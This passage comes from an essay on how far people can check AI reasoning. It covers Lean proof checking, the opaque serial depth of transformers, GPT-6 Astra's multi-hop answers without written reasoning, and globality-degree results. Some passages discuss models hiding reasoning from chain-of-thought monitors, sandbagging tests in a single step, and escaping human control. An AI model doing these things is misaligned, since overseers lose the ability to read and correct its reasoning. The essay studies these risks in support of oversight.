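They have since released con-leche, a kernel that comes with a proof of its own consistency. De Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) reports that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision, and that con-leche can check Lean's whole mathematics library in about 100 seconds. The proof doesn't cover bugs in the software that runs the kernel, so a second version in another programming language guards against those. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) recounts how mathematicians used con-leche to check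 an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026.

### Fifteen thousand pages

The classification of finite simple groups shows how far this kind of checking can go. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The classification lists them and proves the list is complete. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, spread across more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

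Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's staff, translated the proof into Lean in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of code. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million declarations (individual definitions and results), so the average declaration is about 21 lines long.

*AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes an earlier project in which a team led from Tsinghua University formalised four theorems that the classification relies on. The resulting network has 30,298 statements and 186,187 dependencies, an average fan-in of about six. The average doesn't show the largest fan-in or how long the statements are. The longest chain is 458 levels deep, so a human reader who judged each level correctly 99.9% of the time would have a 63% chance of getting through it without a mistake.

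The translation also exposed errors in the published work. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom lists 34 departures from the published record as more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces it to a 1986 proof, which made a claim that fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and proved a new theorem to fill the gap, so the classification still holds.

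Other proofs have also been formalised. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* that Claude took 11 days to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

Very long arguments can therefore be broken into steps that a machine can check, at least in mathematics. But both theorems already had human proofs, so these projects are stronger evidence that AI agents can fill in and repair a decomposition than that they can invent one.

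### Whether the formal statement is the right one

A kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though nobody could prove it.

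An error in the other direction is more dangerous. If the statement included a condition that no numbers could meet, it would be easy to prove, but the proof would have no bearing on Fermat's problem.

The meaning of the classification's final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, a tiny fraction of the proof's 43.1 million lines, so formalisation has left people much less to check. But Xena knew of nobody who had carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, 26 exceptional groups on the list. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it, because the theorem would have been false if a faulty definition had left a real group off the list. A definition that let in too much would be harder to notice.

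Sometimes the formal theorem differs from the informal one. OpenAI released Lean code with about 290 of its mathematics papers in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. Lean's manual recommends that someone trustworthy write the statement first. A tool then checks that the submitted proof is of exactly that statement, including every definition it depends on.

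Even when the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the formal proof may not follow the written one. An AI translator succeeds when Lean accepts its output, so it can replace a faulty argument with a sound one without flagging the change. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, and that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can still rely on the Lean proof, but an overseer can't use it to check whether the model's written reasoning was sound.

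Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve. This result rules out a translator that is always faithful, but it doesn't show how often a good translator will fail on ordinary text.

### Reasoning without agreed axioms

Doctors and judges, unlike mathematicians, don't have a broadly agreed set of assumptions, and much of their reasoning is provisional. A doctor may reasonably infer flu from a patient's symptoms and then drop the diagnosis after a negative test. In the classical logic that these solvers use, adding premises never stops a conclusion from following. To formalise the doctor's inference, someone would have to weaken the conclusion to "probably flu" and supply rules for probability, or list every exception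 in advance. VeriCoT's results fit this difficulty, since only 15% of the chains about tax law passed even though tax law has written rules.

In such fields a formal check can still help by making assumptions explicit. Someone who disagrees with a conclusion can see which premise they would have to reject, though the solver can't settle whether they would be right.

### How the model found the proof

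The kernel checks a proof the same way however it was produced, so people can trust valid proofs from untrustworthy authors. For the same reason, a valid proof reveals little about its author. Like any other check of the steps, the kernel can't measure faithfulness.

People can also check a proof without understanding it. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, so a team led by Johan Commelin set out to check it in Lean. According to slides from Lean (2026), they verified and even simplified the proof without fully understanding it. That may be enough for a theorem. But an overseer often wants to know why a model recommends a plan, and checking that the plan is consistent with its stated premises doesn't explain why.

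## How much reasoning fits inside one written step

Lean's kernel rejects a proof with an inference missing. A chain of thought doesn't have to meet that standard, so a model can go from the pens question straight to "£9" and leave five sums unwritten. How much it can leave out depends on how much work it can do without writing anything down. Until recently, models seemed able to do very little this way, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can do a good deal more than earlier models.

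### Why long reasoning has passed through text

Which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the capital of the home country of the composer of *In the Hall of the Mountain King*?

1. The composer is Edvard Grieg.
2. His home country is Norway.
3. Its capital is Oslo.
4. "Oslo" has four letters.
5. Element number four is beryllium.

Each lookup depends on the previous answer, so the chain has five hops. Extra helpers wouldn't speed it up, because nobody can look up the capital before somebody has found the country.

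A transformer processes all the tokens of the question in parallel, but it has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. Suppose a model works out "Norway" at layer 30, but the part of the network that connects countries with their capitals is at layer 20. Layer 20 can use that result only if the model writes "Norway", which then enters the bottom of the stack as a new token. Writing all five answers gives the model a new pass through the layers for each one, instead of the single pass it would have for all five hops if it had to answer immediately.

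Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written chain to the working that people jot down for a hard maths problem. An overseer can read each token in the chain, but a token holds little information. If a model chooses from about 152,000 possible tokens, each choice carries at most log₂ 152,000 ≈ 17 bits, whereas the top layer holds thousands of numbers. Most of what the model has computed at that point doesn't fit into the token.

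Earlier models had trouble with just two hops. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) gives the example of asking who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is. Models could answer such questions by first writing that the performer is John Lennon, but they often failed when they had to name Yoko Ono straight away. If two hops were difficult, complicated plans would presumably have to pass through text, where a monitor could see them.

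### Counting the depth

Opaque serial depth measures this limit as the length of the longest run of operations between two readable points. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how to count it on a very small network, which takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units, and outputs one number. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one, and each operation can combine at most two numbers.

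- **First layer:** every unit multiplies the input by a weight (1) and replaces negatives with zero (1), for a depth of 2.
- **Second layer:** every unit multiplies its four inputs by weights (1), adds the four products (2) and replaces negatives with zero (1), for a depth of 4. The addition takes two rounds because the unit can add two pairs at the same time and then add the two sums.
- **Output:** the network multiplies four values by weights (1) and adds the products (2), for a depth of 3.

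The total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening each layer from four units to 1,024 increases the rounds per addition from two to ten, which raises the depth only to 25.

The circuit depth of Gemma 3 27B is at most 11,662 at its maximum text length, compared with 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters, but its upper bound is only 2.6 times as high. Nearly all of the operations counted are small pieces of arithmetic, so neither figure is a number of inferences. The true depths may also be lower, because somebody might find a shallower circuit that computes the same thing. Working out such a bound by hand can take hours, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that does it in seconds and overestimates by about 28%.

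Sheffield and colleagues give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ length + 17)

Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model, and length is the number of tokens in the text. Both logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the width adds 240 to this depth, while doubling the number of layers doubles it. This figure isn't comparable with the ones for Gemma, because Sheffield and colleagues let a single operation do more than Brown-Cohen and colleagues do.

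No open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 by this measure, and Sheffield and colleagues would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Developers have lengthened computations by letting models write more, which leaves the opaque part about as short as before. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of long runs of operations that take very little compute, and Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition.

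### Designs that skip the text

The reassuring numbers hold only if text is the only way for information to return from the model's last layer to its first. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, feeds the output of its layers back into the same layers before it writes a token. Other designs replace the written chain with internal values, which the model passes from one "thought" to the next without turning them into words. These changes would affect the 60-layer model above as follows.

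| Design | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 5,160 |
| All 60 layers looped twice | 10,320 |
| 1,000 unwritten thoughts before the answer | 5,160,000 |
| Unreadable memory that persists between questions | no fixed limit |

Looping twice is no worse by this measure than building an ordinary model with 120 layers. The worry is that a developer can loop ten or a hundred times without making the model larger. With the memory, the longest unread path has no fixed limit, because the model can read from the memory, compute something, and write the result back for next time, and each round makes the path longer.

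Older recurrent networks pass a signal from each token to the next as well as up through the layers, so the longest path of computation grows with the length of the text. The same is true of a looped transformer that makes two passes over each token, if the first pass over a new token can read values that the second pass stored for earlier tokens. Computation can then continue from token to token through the whole text without being written out, even though each token gets only two passes.

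The third row also depends on a judgement about what is readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that nobody can read the unwritten thoughts, but they mention the logit lens, a technique that translates internal values into the words they most resemble. If it worked well enough on these thoughts, each one would count as a readable point, and the bound would drop from about five million to about five thousand without any change to the network.

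Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two kinds of evidence to make the judgement less arbitrary. The first is whether people can use the contents of that point alone to answer questions about the model's reasoning, such as whether someone added a hint to the prompt. The second is what training optimised that point to do. If a model learned to produce text by imitating people, the text probably means roughly what people would mean by it, though this argument gets weaker as developers train the chain of thought harder for other purposes. Sheffield and colleagues based their standard on a fairly permissive version of the second idea.

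A text diffusion model drafts all its tokens at once and then revises the whole draft several times. Each draft is in plain words, so the depth of computation between drafts is no more than that of one pass through the model. But the drafts don't have to explain why the model changed anything, whereas human-style working often does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't capture this difference.

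### Many steps in a few layers

A network of small depth can still carry out some long procedures, because they have shortcuts. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and somebody swaps pairs of cups 1,024 times. Following the ball takes 1,024 steps if you watch one swap at a time. But two swaps in a row amount to a single rearrangement of the cups, and you can work out that rearrangement without knowing where the ball is. So one part of a network can combine swaps 1 and 2 while another combines swaps 3 and 4, and so on. This first round leaves 512 rearrangements, and combining those in pairs leaves 256. After ten rounds one remains, which gives the final position of every cup.

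*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves that a transformer can reproduce T steps of any machine that has a fixed number of states and reads one symbol at a time, using a number of layers that grows only with log T. For many of these machines, a constant number of layers is enough.

Other problems probably have no such shortcut. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a result from complexity theory about planning when the outcomes of actions are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, no shallow circuit of reasonable size can solve that problem in general. So a limit on depth does force a model to write down some of its reasoning, but not every step that a person would take. Researchers can't work out from theory alone which steps a particular model can skip, so they have to test it.

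### What models can do without writing

One way to express the results is as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time, in this case without any written reasoning. According to Subramani, who tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, earlier models seemed to have horizons of two to three minutes, and the figure had been doubling about once a year. At that rate, going from three minutes to 30 would take more than three years.

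*Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper based on data through April, gave a median prediction that the horizon could pass seven minutes by 2028, and expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In a follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same team ran Astra on the same tasks and put its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra came close to the maximum score. The point at which it would fail half the time therefore lies beyond most of the available tasks, and researchers have to extrapolate. Astra's gains were especially clear on tasks that require one step after another, such as chains of lookups, causal reasoning and puzzles.

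The UK AI Security Institute found a similar jump in mathematics, in tests that Taylor and colleagues published in December 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports that Astra, without writing any working, solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model managed problems that would take about six minutes. Both figures are estimates of the problems' difficulty, and the institute's previous estimate for Astra was 30 minutes.

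These minutes can't be converted into a number of steps. Subramani notes that Astra still fails some questions that a person who knew the relevant facts could answer in under two minutes. Someone working on a competition problem for 40 minutes may spend most of that time on approaches that fail, while a network can pursue many approaches in parallel or recognise a trick from its training data. A chain of lookups offers fewer such shortcuts, so it is a better test of serial reasoning.

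### Counting hops

Subramani wrote 24 prompts, most of them multi-hop questions, and gave each one at least 20 times to Astra and to an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of 540 samples per model. Subramani instructed the models to give the answer with their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time. Many of the questions were new, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. To keep models from memorising them later, Subramani left the worked answers out of the LessWrong version of the post, so the Mountain King question above is an imitation.

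One of the original questions also ends with a chemical element. It starts from a physicist's birthplace and goes through a river, a capital city, and the inventor that city's airport is named after. Subramani also asked shorter versions with the first few links filled in. In the hop counts below, counting the letters and naming the element are separate hops.

| Hops left for the model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
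|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 0% |
| 5 | 62% | 4% |
| 4 | 70% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 30% |

The most informative comparison is between the first two rows. The six-hop version requires only one more fact, the physicist's birthplace, which is very well known, yet Astra's accuracy falls from 62% to 20%. Astra surely knew the birthplace, so it must have lacked room for one more lookup.

Subramani's overall impression is that Astra's limit is around four or five hops when at least one involves a fairly rare fact, and that Sol's is around two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Neither model ever decoded a short cipher from a single example.

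This was a quick study, as Subramani acknowledges. The middle two rows of the table come from 50 samples each and the others from 20. With 50 samples, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way, so the difference between 62% and 70% may not be real. Subramani also chose this question because it was instructive, and running the same prompt many times doesn't show how other prompts would turn out.

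Models can also sometimes skip a hop. In another question, Subramani replaced the name of a drink with "the national drink" of a country, which was identified only by its flag. This should add two hops, but Astra still answered correctly every time. Perhaps the flag and the drink are so closely associated in the training data that the model never had to identify the country. Subramani thinks such shortcuts are possible for some of the questions but unlikely for most.

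### Recurrent depth or better pretraining

Just before Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model used recurrent depth and would reveal less of its thinking. The report alarmed many safety researchers. Hashim quotes one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that if the report was true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

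OpenAI disputed that interpretation. The company denied that Astra's thinking takes place in a hidden layer and said that, although Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, this wasn't intentional (Axios, *AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was committed to keeping the chain of thought interpretable (Kahn, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, 2026). He also said that the computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4 (华尔街见闻, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*).

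That statement is consistent with looping, such as running a stack of layers twice. Sheffield and colleagues equate a doubling through looping with years of ordinary scaling, so a factor of two isn't small. If each lookup takes a fixed number of layers, doubling the depth would roughly double the number of hops, which is about the gap Subramani found between Sol and Astra. I wouldn't put much weight on this match, because the hop counts are rough and outsiders don't know how deep Sol is.

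Subramani thinks looping may help more than its depth suggests. In the Mountain King example, the model found "Norway" at layer 30 but needed layer 20 to look up the capital. A second pass lets it use layer 20 again. Looping also carries back the full set of internal values, rather than the 17 bits of a single token.

The main alternative explanation is better pretraining. Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. OpenAI's November 2026 study used perplexity to link better text prediction with better unwritten reasoning, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of a strong correlation. The link makes sense because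 people often skip their working when they write, and a model that has to predict the next word of such a text must do the missing working silently.

Subramani objects that greater intelligence is hardly an explanation, because some specific mechanism has to make the extra lookups possible. That's fair, but better pretraining might provide such a mechanism. For example, a model could learn to store the same fact in several layers, so that there is a copy in a layer after the point where it needs the fact.

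The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also doubts that looping is to blame. He argues that stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and so backtrack less, 华尔街见闻 reports. He notes that Luna, another model in the GPT-5.6 family, needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. This is a good explanation of why a chain of thought might get shorter, but not of how a model can answer a five-hop question without one.

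Looping and pretraining may well both contribute. OpenAI's study found some changes in architecture also improve unwritten reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues say the cause of Astra's lower monitorability is unclear, although the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. A cleaner test would compare a looped and an unlooped model with the same perplexity on new multi-hop questions.

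The pretraining explanation is arguably more worrying for oversight. A developer can choose not to loop a model, or can publish its depth and accept a limit. But every developer tries to make models better at predicting text, and if that alone lets models skip more steps, the written chain will become less necessary even in a standard transformer.

### What a short step can hide

Suppose a developer requires every step to be one short sentence that cites at most two premises. A model could answer the Mountain King question like this:

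1. The capital in question is Oslo.
2. So the element is beryllium.

Both steps obey the rule, but the first contains three hops and the second contains two, and neither Grieg nor Norway appears anywhere. So a step isn't necessarily small just because its text is short and its fan-in is low.

A local check may not reveal the problem. If the checker is as capable as the model, it can make the same three hops without writing them down and correctly confirm that the capital is Oslo, but a person reading the log still couldn't tell how either model reached that answer. If the model had confused Grieg with Sibelius, the first step would give "Helsinki". The checker might detect the error, but the text wouldn't show which lookup had failed.

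Isolated contexts and short carried states don't solve this either, because they control what a model can read, and the hidden hops in this example need only the question and the model's memory. A developer could ask for one lookup per step, but would need a way to check that the model complied.

Testing a model without written reasoning gives some idea of how much reasoning a step could hide. If the model can solve a problem without writing anything, it may not need any of the steps it writes. If it always fails without writing and succeeds with it, some of its reasoning probably takes place in the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments on this second kind of task, in which models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read their chain of thought. Fewer tasks will be of this kind as models become able to solve longer problems without writing.

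How much this matters depends on what an overseer is worried about. Subramani guesses that a model would need no more than about three hops to do badly on a test on purpose, considerably more to hide this from determined investigators, and a lot to escape human control. If these guesses are about right, Astra can already fit the simplest kind of deception into a single step, but long schemes still require reasoning in text.

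All these results come from models told to answer immediately, so they don't show how often a model skips steps when it is free to write. Written steps still help on hard problems, which usually favours writing them out, though training that penalises the content of the chain of thought can discourage it. A researcher could test whether a model relies on a particular written step by altering it, as in the pens problem. If "Norway" is changed to "Finland" halfway through, a model that relies on the written word should go on to Helsinki, eight letters and oxygen.

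## Conclusions that depend on many premises at once

In the Mountain King question, each lookup needs only the answer before it. Other conclusions depend on many facts together, and anyone who sees only a few of them learns nothing about the answer. Even when a rule allows only two premises per step, a series of small steps often leads to such conclusions. But the model has to find those steps, and for some problems the intermediate statements become very long.

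### Two triangles or one hexagon

Six one-way roads connect six towns:

C→E, F→B, A→D, E→A, D→F, B→C

You can drive from A to B because the roads form a single loop, A→D→F→B→C→E→A. If the roads out of E and F swapped destinations, the roads would form two triangles, A→D→F→A and B→C→E→B, and you could not get from A to B.

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, call this the cycle task. In general it has 2n towns. In half of the maps, the towns form one loop, with the start and the destination halfway round from each other. In the other half, they form two loops of n towns each, with the start in one and the destination in the other. The town names and the order of the roads are random.

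For n = 3, the map is either a hexagon or two triangles, and seeing two roads is never enough to tell which. In both maps, 6 of the 15 possible pairs of roads join end to end. Seeing three roads can settle it if they form a triangle, but three roads picked at random from two triangles do so only one time in ten. With two loops of seven, seven random roads form a complete loop only one time in 1,716, so on a large map, seeing half of the roads is almost no help.

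### Globality degree

Abbe and colleagues turn this into a measure called the globality degree. Take inputs of N tokens, each with an answer Y. The globality degree is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions in the input satisfies

I(X[S], P; Y) ≥ 1/Nᶜ

for some constant c. X[S] stands for the tokens at those positions, and P for the number of times each token occurs in the whole input. I is mutual information, which measures how much these two things tell you about Y and is zero if they tell you nothing. The bar on the right is very low. A clue can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than some power of the input's length.

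In the cycle task, the token counts don't help predict the answer, because every town appears once at the start of a road and once at the end. Looking at fewer than n roads doesn't help either, so the globality degree is at least n.

In other tasks, counting how often each symbol appears is enough to find the answer. Whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s depends on every symbol, but the globality degree is low because the total number of 1s gives the answer. If the question is about a fixed half of the string's N symbols, the total doesn't help, and both answers remain equally likely until every symbol in that half is known, so the degree is N/2.

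Globality degree is therefore different from fan-in. An election result depends on every vote, so its fan-in is high, but each vote gives a little information about who won. When the globality degree is high, small samples of the input give no usable information about the result.

### Training with and without worked steps

Abbe and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on only the cycle task. A model with 10 million parameters failed to learn the task for n = 7 and above within 100,000 training rounds of 512 new maps each, about 51 million maps in total. The amount of training needed grew roughly exponentially with n, and models with 25 and 85 million parameters showed the same pattern.

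The regular shape of the maps matters because less regular maps allow shortcuts. On random maps with 24 towns and 24 roads, a model soon reached about 80% accuracy. It had mostly learned to answer "not connected" when no road left the start or no road entered the destination, a rule that scores about 82% by itself. On maps made only of loops, where every town has a road in and a road out, the model answered "connected" every time and was right half the time.

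The cycle task becomes easy if the model follows one road at a time:

1. A leads to D.
2. D leads to F, so A leads to F.
3. F leads to B, so A leads to B.

Each step depends only on the town reached so far and one road, so anyone can check it from those two premises. Very small steps can therefore lead to an answer that depends on the whole map.

Abbe and colleagues call written steps like these a scratchpad, and they compare three kinds. An agnostic scratchpad gives the model room to write but no examples of what to write. Training scores the text only by whether the final answer is right. According to their theory, this kind of scratchpad doesn't remove the barrier.

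In an educated scratchpad, the training data contains the correct steps. The road-following steps above reduce the globality degree of the cycle task from at least n to 3, and the models learned the task easily as n grew. For the parity of half a string, writing a running parity after each symbol reduces the degree to 2, and a model learned the parity of 200 symbols out of 400.

However, supplying the steps didn't teach the models to take more steps than they had trained on. On maps with 24 towns, a model trained on 6-road routes was perfect on new routes of that length but failed on 12-road routes.

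The remedy was an inductive scratchpad, in which the model generates each step from only the question and the previous step. The program also renumbers the positions, so that the tenth step has the same position numbers as the first. This builds into training the same idea as the carried state in the Towers of Hanoi experiment. A model with this scratchpad could handle the routes of 12 roads. Models trained on parities of up to 30 symbols worked on up to 50 or 55 symbols, depending on the run, and models trained to add numbers of up to 4 digits could add numbers of up to 26 digits. The addition result needed an unnatural input format with random filler text before each number. With a format closer to ordinary sums, models extended from 10 digits to 18.

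### What the theorems cover

Abbe and colleagues prove that training fails on a variant of the cycle task. In this variant, three routes run side by side through n stages and may change places between stages. After the last stage they rejoin the start, forming either one long loop or three short ones. Each stage works like a swap in the earlier example of a ball under five cups, and the answer depends on all the stages in order.

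The proof relies on that order. Swapping neighbouring stages produces an almost unrelated question, but the model's position markers are random before training, so it does not favour the true order over a scrambled one. Training then changes the model almost exactly as it would if the answers were random, and the difference shrinks exponentially with n. A second theorem extends this to agnostic scratchpads.

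The cups example showed that a shallow network can solve this kind of problem, so the theorems are about whether training can find such a network.

Both theorems assume that every token in the question can draw on every other, including later ones, whereas most language models let tokens draw only on earlier ones. The general rule, still a conjecture, is that a transformer of this type can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays constant as the input grows. Abbe and colleagues make a matching conjecture for agnostic scratchpads.

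All of this concerns models trained from scratch. Pretraining exposes a current language model to vast numbers of worked solutions, so it can already perform many useful kinds of step before anyone trains it on a particular task.

### Whether finding the steps is the obstacle

These results suggest that models struggle to find the steps, since the steps are easy for them once somebody supplies them. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) draws the same distinction in general terms, between extra written computation, which increases what a model can express, and supervision of the intermediate steps, which increases what it can learn.

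Reinforcement learning is a more realistic test, because it often rewards only the final answer. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a transformer that can already perform each single step but cannot combine them. Rewarding final answers provably teaches it to combine steps up to a critical number. Beyond that number, almost every attempt fails, so the reward gives the model little indication of how to improve. Training on correct steps overcomes this problem.

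Some evidence points the other way. *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign* (2026) follows searches that started from a random policy and reached a perfect score on problems with six multiplications, without ever accepting a change that lowered the reward. These problems were small, though, and the runs were selected because they succeeded. Abbe and colleagues also found that easier examples can partly replace worked steps. When they mixed in maps with smaller loops, their model began to learn n = 7 within 30,000 rounds, although supplying the steps was still far more efficient.

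Models that have learned to write long chains of thought can find such steps on their own. In *Lost in Transmission*, Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025) tested language models on several problems that depend on the whole input, including whether a path connects two points. When they had to answer directly, GPT-4o and other models failed even on fairly small examples. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well but wrote very many tokens.

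Some of that length may be unavoidable. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer in which each attention head attends to one position at a time. They prove that for parity and for finding paths, the chain of thought must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. An answer that depends on every input doesn't always require a long chain, however. Whether a thousand lamps are all on depends on every lamp, but this transformer can answer without a chain because a head can attend directly to a lamp that is off, if there is one.

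Amiri and colleagues also trained models on strings of up to 500 symbols and had them write only every kth running parity. The models succeeded only up to about k = 3, which meant skipping two of every three parities.

Their results agree with the globality theory on the cycle task but not on the parity of a whole string. Parity has a low globality degree because it depends only on the number of 1s, so Abbe and colleagues expect that some ordinary transformer can learn it. In practice, transformers have struggled with parity on long inputs unless they write out steps. Globality degree therefore doesn't capture everything that makes a problem hard to answer without writing out steps.

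### Two premises at a time

You can turn any inference from many premises into steps with a fan-in of at most two. Suppose a conclusion follows from forty premises. The first step combines premises 1 and 2 into the statement "1 and 2". The second step adds premise 3 to get "1 and 2 and 3", and so on until one statement contains all forty. The last step derives the conclusion from that statement.

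Every step satisfies the rule, but the reasoning is no easier to check. The 39 combined statements repeat the premises 819 times in total, and the last inference is exactly as hard as the original. A limit on fan-in therefore helps little unless the developer also limits the length of each statement.

If the forty premises are prices and the conclusion is their total, each statement can be short. After the tenth price, the running total can replace the first ten prices in all later steps. In the cycle task, the name of the current town can replace the earlier steps in the same way. The method works when a short statement can replace everything that came before it. A model could also compress the premises into learned internal values, but then nobody could read the intermediate statements.

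### When the statements have to be wide

Sometimes no short statements will do, at least in a given language. The best-understood example is resolution, a system of proof that works only with clauses. A clause is a list of claims joined by "or", such as "it is raining or it is snowing". Each claim in it, or its denial, is a literal. The one rule takes two clauses that disagree about a claim and merges the rest of them:

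- It is raining or it is snowing.
- It is not snowing or it is cold.
- Therefore, it is raining or it is cold.

A proof that a set of clauses is contradictory applies this rule until it reaches the empty clause, which is always false. Every step has a fan-in of two. The width of a proof is the number of literals in its longest clause.

Ben-Sasson and Wigderson, in *Short proofs are narrow*, showed in 2001 that width and length are connected. Suppose the clauses involve v variables, the longest starting clause has w₀ literals, and every proof of the contradiction needs a width of at least w. Using the constants in the version of the argument that Beyersdorff (2026), in *Introduction to Proof Complexity*, gives, the number of clauses in any proof is at least

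exp((w − w₀)² / 8v)

With 10,000 variables and a width 2,000 above the starting width, the proof needs at least e⁵⁰ clauses, or about 5 × 10²¹. If the extra width is only 100, the bound is about 1, which is too low to be useful. If a proof may use each derived clause only once, the bound is much stronger, at 2^(w − w₀), where w − w₀ is the extra width.

The argument turns a short proof into a narrow one. A short proof can't contain many wide clauses, and v variables give only 2v literals, so some literal must appear in a fair share of the wide clauses. Assuming that literal is true satisfies every clause containing it, and those clauses can be dropped. After enough such assumptions, no wide clauses are left. Removing each assumption then adds only a little width.

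In a narrow proof, every statement is short. Some formulas have short proofs, but all their narrow proofs are exponentially long. A developer who forces statements to be short may therefore need far more of them.

### A party with an impossible number of handshakes

For some sets of clauses, every resolution proof is both wide and extremely long. One family, called Tseitin formulas, can be described as a puzzle about handshakes. Each of n guests at a party knows three of the others and may have shaken hands only with them. Each guest reports whether they shook an odd or an even number of hands. Every handshake adds one to the totals of two guests, so the number of guests who report "odd" must be even, and if it is odd, at least one report is wrong.

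If a chain of acquaintances connects every guest to every other, leaving out any one report makes the rest consistent. The contradiction therefore depends on every report, much as the answer to the cycle task depends on the whole map.

Beyersdorff explains why a resolution proof of this contradiction must contain a wide clause by counting the fewest reports from which each clause follows. A starting clause needs only one, and the empty clause needs all n. A new clause needs at most as many as its two premises together. The first clause to need at least a third of the reports therefore comes from two clauses that each need less than a third, so it needs less than two-thirds.

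Deriving this clause requires the reports of a certain group of guests. The clause must mention every possible handshake between that group and the other guests. Suppose the clause is false and only one of the group's reports is wrong, and the guest who made it knows somebody outside the group. Changing whether those two shook hands makes all the group's reports true. The clause follows from those reports, so it must become true too, which can only happen if it mentions that handshake.

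In some networks of acquaintances, every group of this size has a number of outside acquaintances proportional to n. The width is then proportional to n as well, and the length of the proof grows exponentially.

A person would notice that every handshake counts twice, then go through the reports, keeping track of whether the number of "odd" ones so far is odd or even. That takes n small steps. Resolution can't keep track this way because a single clause can't state that a total is odd.

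Beyersdorff gives a similar contrast for the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons don't fit into n holes with one in each. Resolution proofs of it are exponentially long, but Cutting Planes, a system that can add up inequalities, has proofs whose length grows only as a power of n.

Ordinary language can express totals, so these bounds don't apply directly to chains of thought. They still give reason to doubt that the only obstacle is finding the steps. In resolution, there are no short steps to find for the handshake puzzle. Elsewhere, finding them may require inventing a concept that makes the intermediate statements short. Yudkowsky doubted that a team of short-lived workers could produce that kind of insight.

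### Few premises can still require a lot of reading

A step with only two premises can still require the model to read a lot of text. When the driver reaches D, the next step uses only the road that starts at D, but that road could be anywhere in the list, so the model has to search the whole list to find it.

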